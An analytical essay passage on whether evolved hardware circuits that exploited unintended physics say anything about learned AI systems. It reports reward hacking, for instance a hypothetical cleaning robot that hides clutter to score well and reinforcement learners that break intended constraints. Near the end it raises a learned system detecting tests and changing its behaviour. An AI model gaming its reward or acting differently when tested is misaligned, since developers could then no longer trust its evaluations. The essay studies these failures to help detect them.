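*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that appeared in August 2026, applies the lesson to machine learning more broadly. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, and argue that complex learning systems in general, not just evolution, produce surprising solutions. Their evidence comes from learning systems, so it doesn't depend on how closely a neural network resembles an evolved circuit. In one of their hypothetical examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cabinets. A better measure of tidiness would expose the hidden clutter, but no better measure of the tone circuit's output would have revealed how the circuit kept time. They also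 argue that the same process produces both these failures and real discoveries, such as AlphaGo's unconventional Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Do the circuits support so general a conclusion?

The evolved circuits were tiny, so they may be a poor guide to systems with billions of parameters. A larger system has more parts that could pick up an unintended influence, and it is harder to inspect. But it may also have more easy and reliable ways to solve a problem, which would make a search less likely to find a strange one. Thompson's setup was unusually likely to produce circuits that exploit physics, because he set a task that depended on timing and removed the clock. When he and Layzell later made a clock available, the evolved circuit used it, although they were also selecting for robustness.

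Ordinary design rules would have prevented most of the physical dependencies. Clocking a circuit makes it insensitive to small differences in delay, and a rule that inputs may connect only to gate terminals fixed one of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's problems. This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments show optimization can't be controlled. But the rules work because engineers know which physical quantities vary and roughly by how much, so they can leave a margin. For a neural network, the unwanted dependency might be a background detail that appears in most training photographs of an object. Engineers can keep some information out of the input, but they have no standard list of such details and no known margin that makes all of them harmless.

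Most of the tests that exposed the circuits' dependencies were simple, such as heating the chip or swapping transistors. Such tests take less work than a full explanation, and learned systems can be tested the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the behavior changes. But somebody has to think of the right thing to change. Layzell learned about the mains disturbance only because somebody disconnected a soldering iron.

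Comparing a device with a model of it requires less guesswork. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica's group suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently on a chip and in a simulator, as a way to find new uses of physics. An engineer who wants to avoid hidden dependencies can make the same comparison and treat any difference as a warning. The tone circuit would have failed this check immediately, even if nobody had suspected stray capacitance.

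Another objection is that a search confined to a simulator cannot exploit radio signals or stray capacitance. This is correct, and it is why the ST5 antenna could not have depended on a nearby computer. But simulators have unintended features too. Koza's circuits drew currents that no real component could carry, and the program in Lehman's collection used an evaluation order that its users had overlooked. These dependencies are easier to investigate than physical ones, because a researcher can record every value in the program and repeat a run exactly. A solution moved out of the simulator may also fail because of physical influences that were absent from the simulator.

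### Which parts apply to learned systems

Some of the argument applies directly to neural networks, because it concerns scores rather than circuits. A network that passes a test may have done so in a way its developers didn't intend, and training that never varies a condition doesn't guarantee how the network will behave when that condition changes. The tone circuit clearly demonstrates both points, since researchers could examine every configuration bit and still took years to explain most of it.

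The physical part of the analogy mostly doesn't apply to neural networks, which usually run on clocked digital chips whose design rules keep small electrical effects from changing the results. Unintended influences on a neural network are more likely to come from the training data, the scoring procedure or the software environment. Finding out whether a particular system depends on one of these requires evidence from that system, not from Thompson's circuit.

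How a system learns also affects what it can exploit. Like intrinsic evolution, reinforcement learning tries actions in an environment and learns from the resulting reward, so anything in the environment that affects the reward can shape what it learns. Dharna and colleagues write that systems trained this way are exceptionally prone to exploiting rewards and breaking intended constraints. A network trained on a fixed set of examples is exposed to a narrower range of influences because it can't act on the world during training to find others, though it can still pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

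The anecdotes don't show how common such dependencies are. Researchers remember and report surprising results much more readily than ordinary ones, and a rate can't be calculated from 26 cases without a count of the systems that behaved as expected. The same is true of the evolved circuits. Bird and Layzell, for example, didn't say how many of their unsuccessful runs amplified radio signals. Estimating a rate for learned systems would require checking a representative sample, including systems that appear to work normally.

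Stronger claims about AI need different evidence. Dharna and colleagues argue that the capabilities of large modern models can make these failures worse. The hardware experiments don't test that claim, because nobody compared weaker and stronger searches on the same task. The experiments also can't show that a system would hide a dependency from its developers. The tone circuit couldn't detect that Thompson was testing it, so heating the chip revealed its drift equally well each time. Simple tests like this become less informative if a learned system can detect them and change its behavior, and researchers have to study the system itself to find out whether it can.
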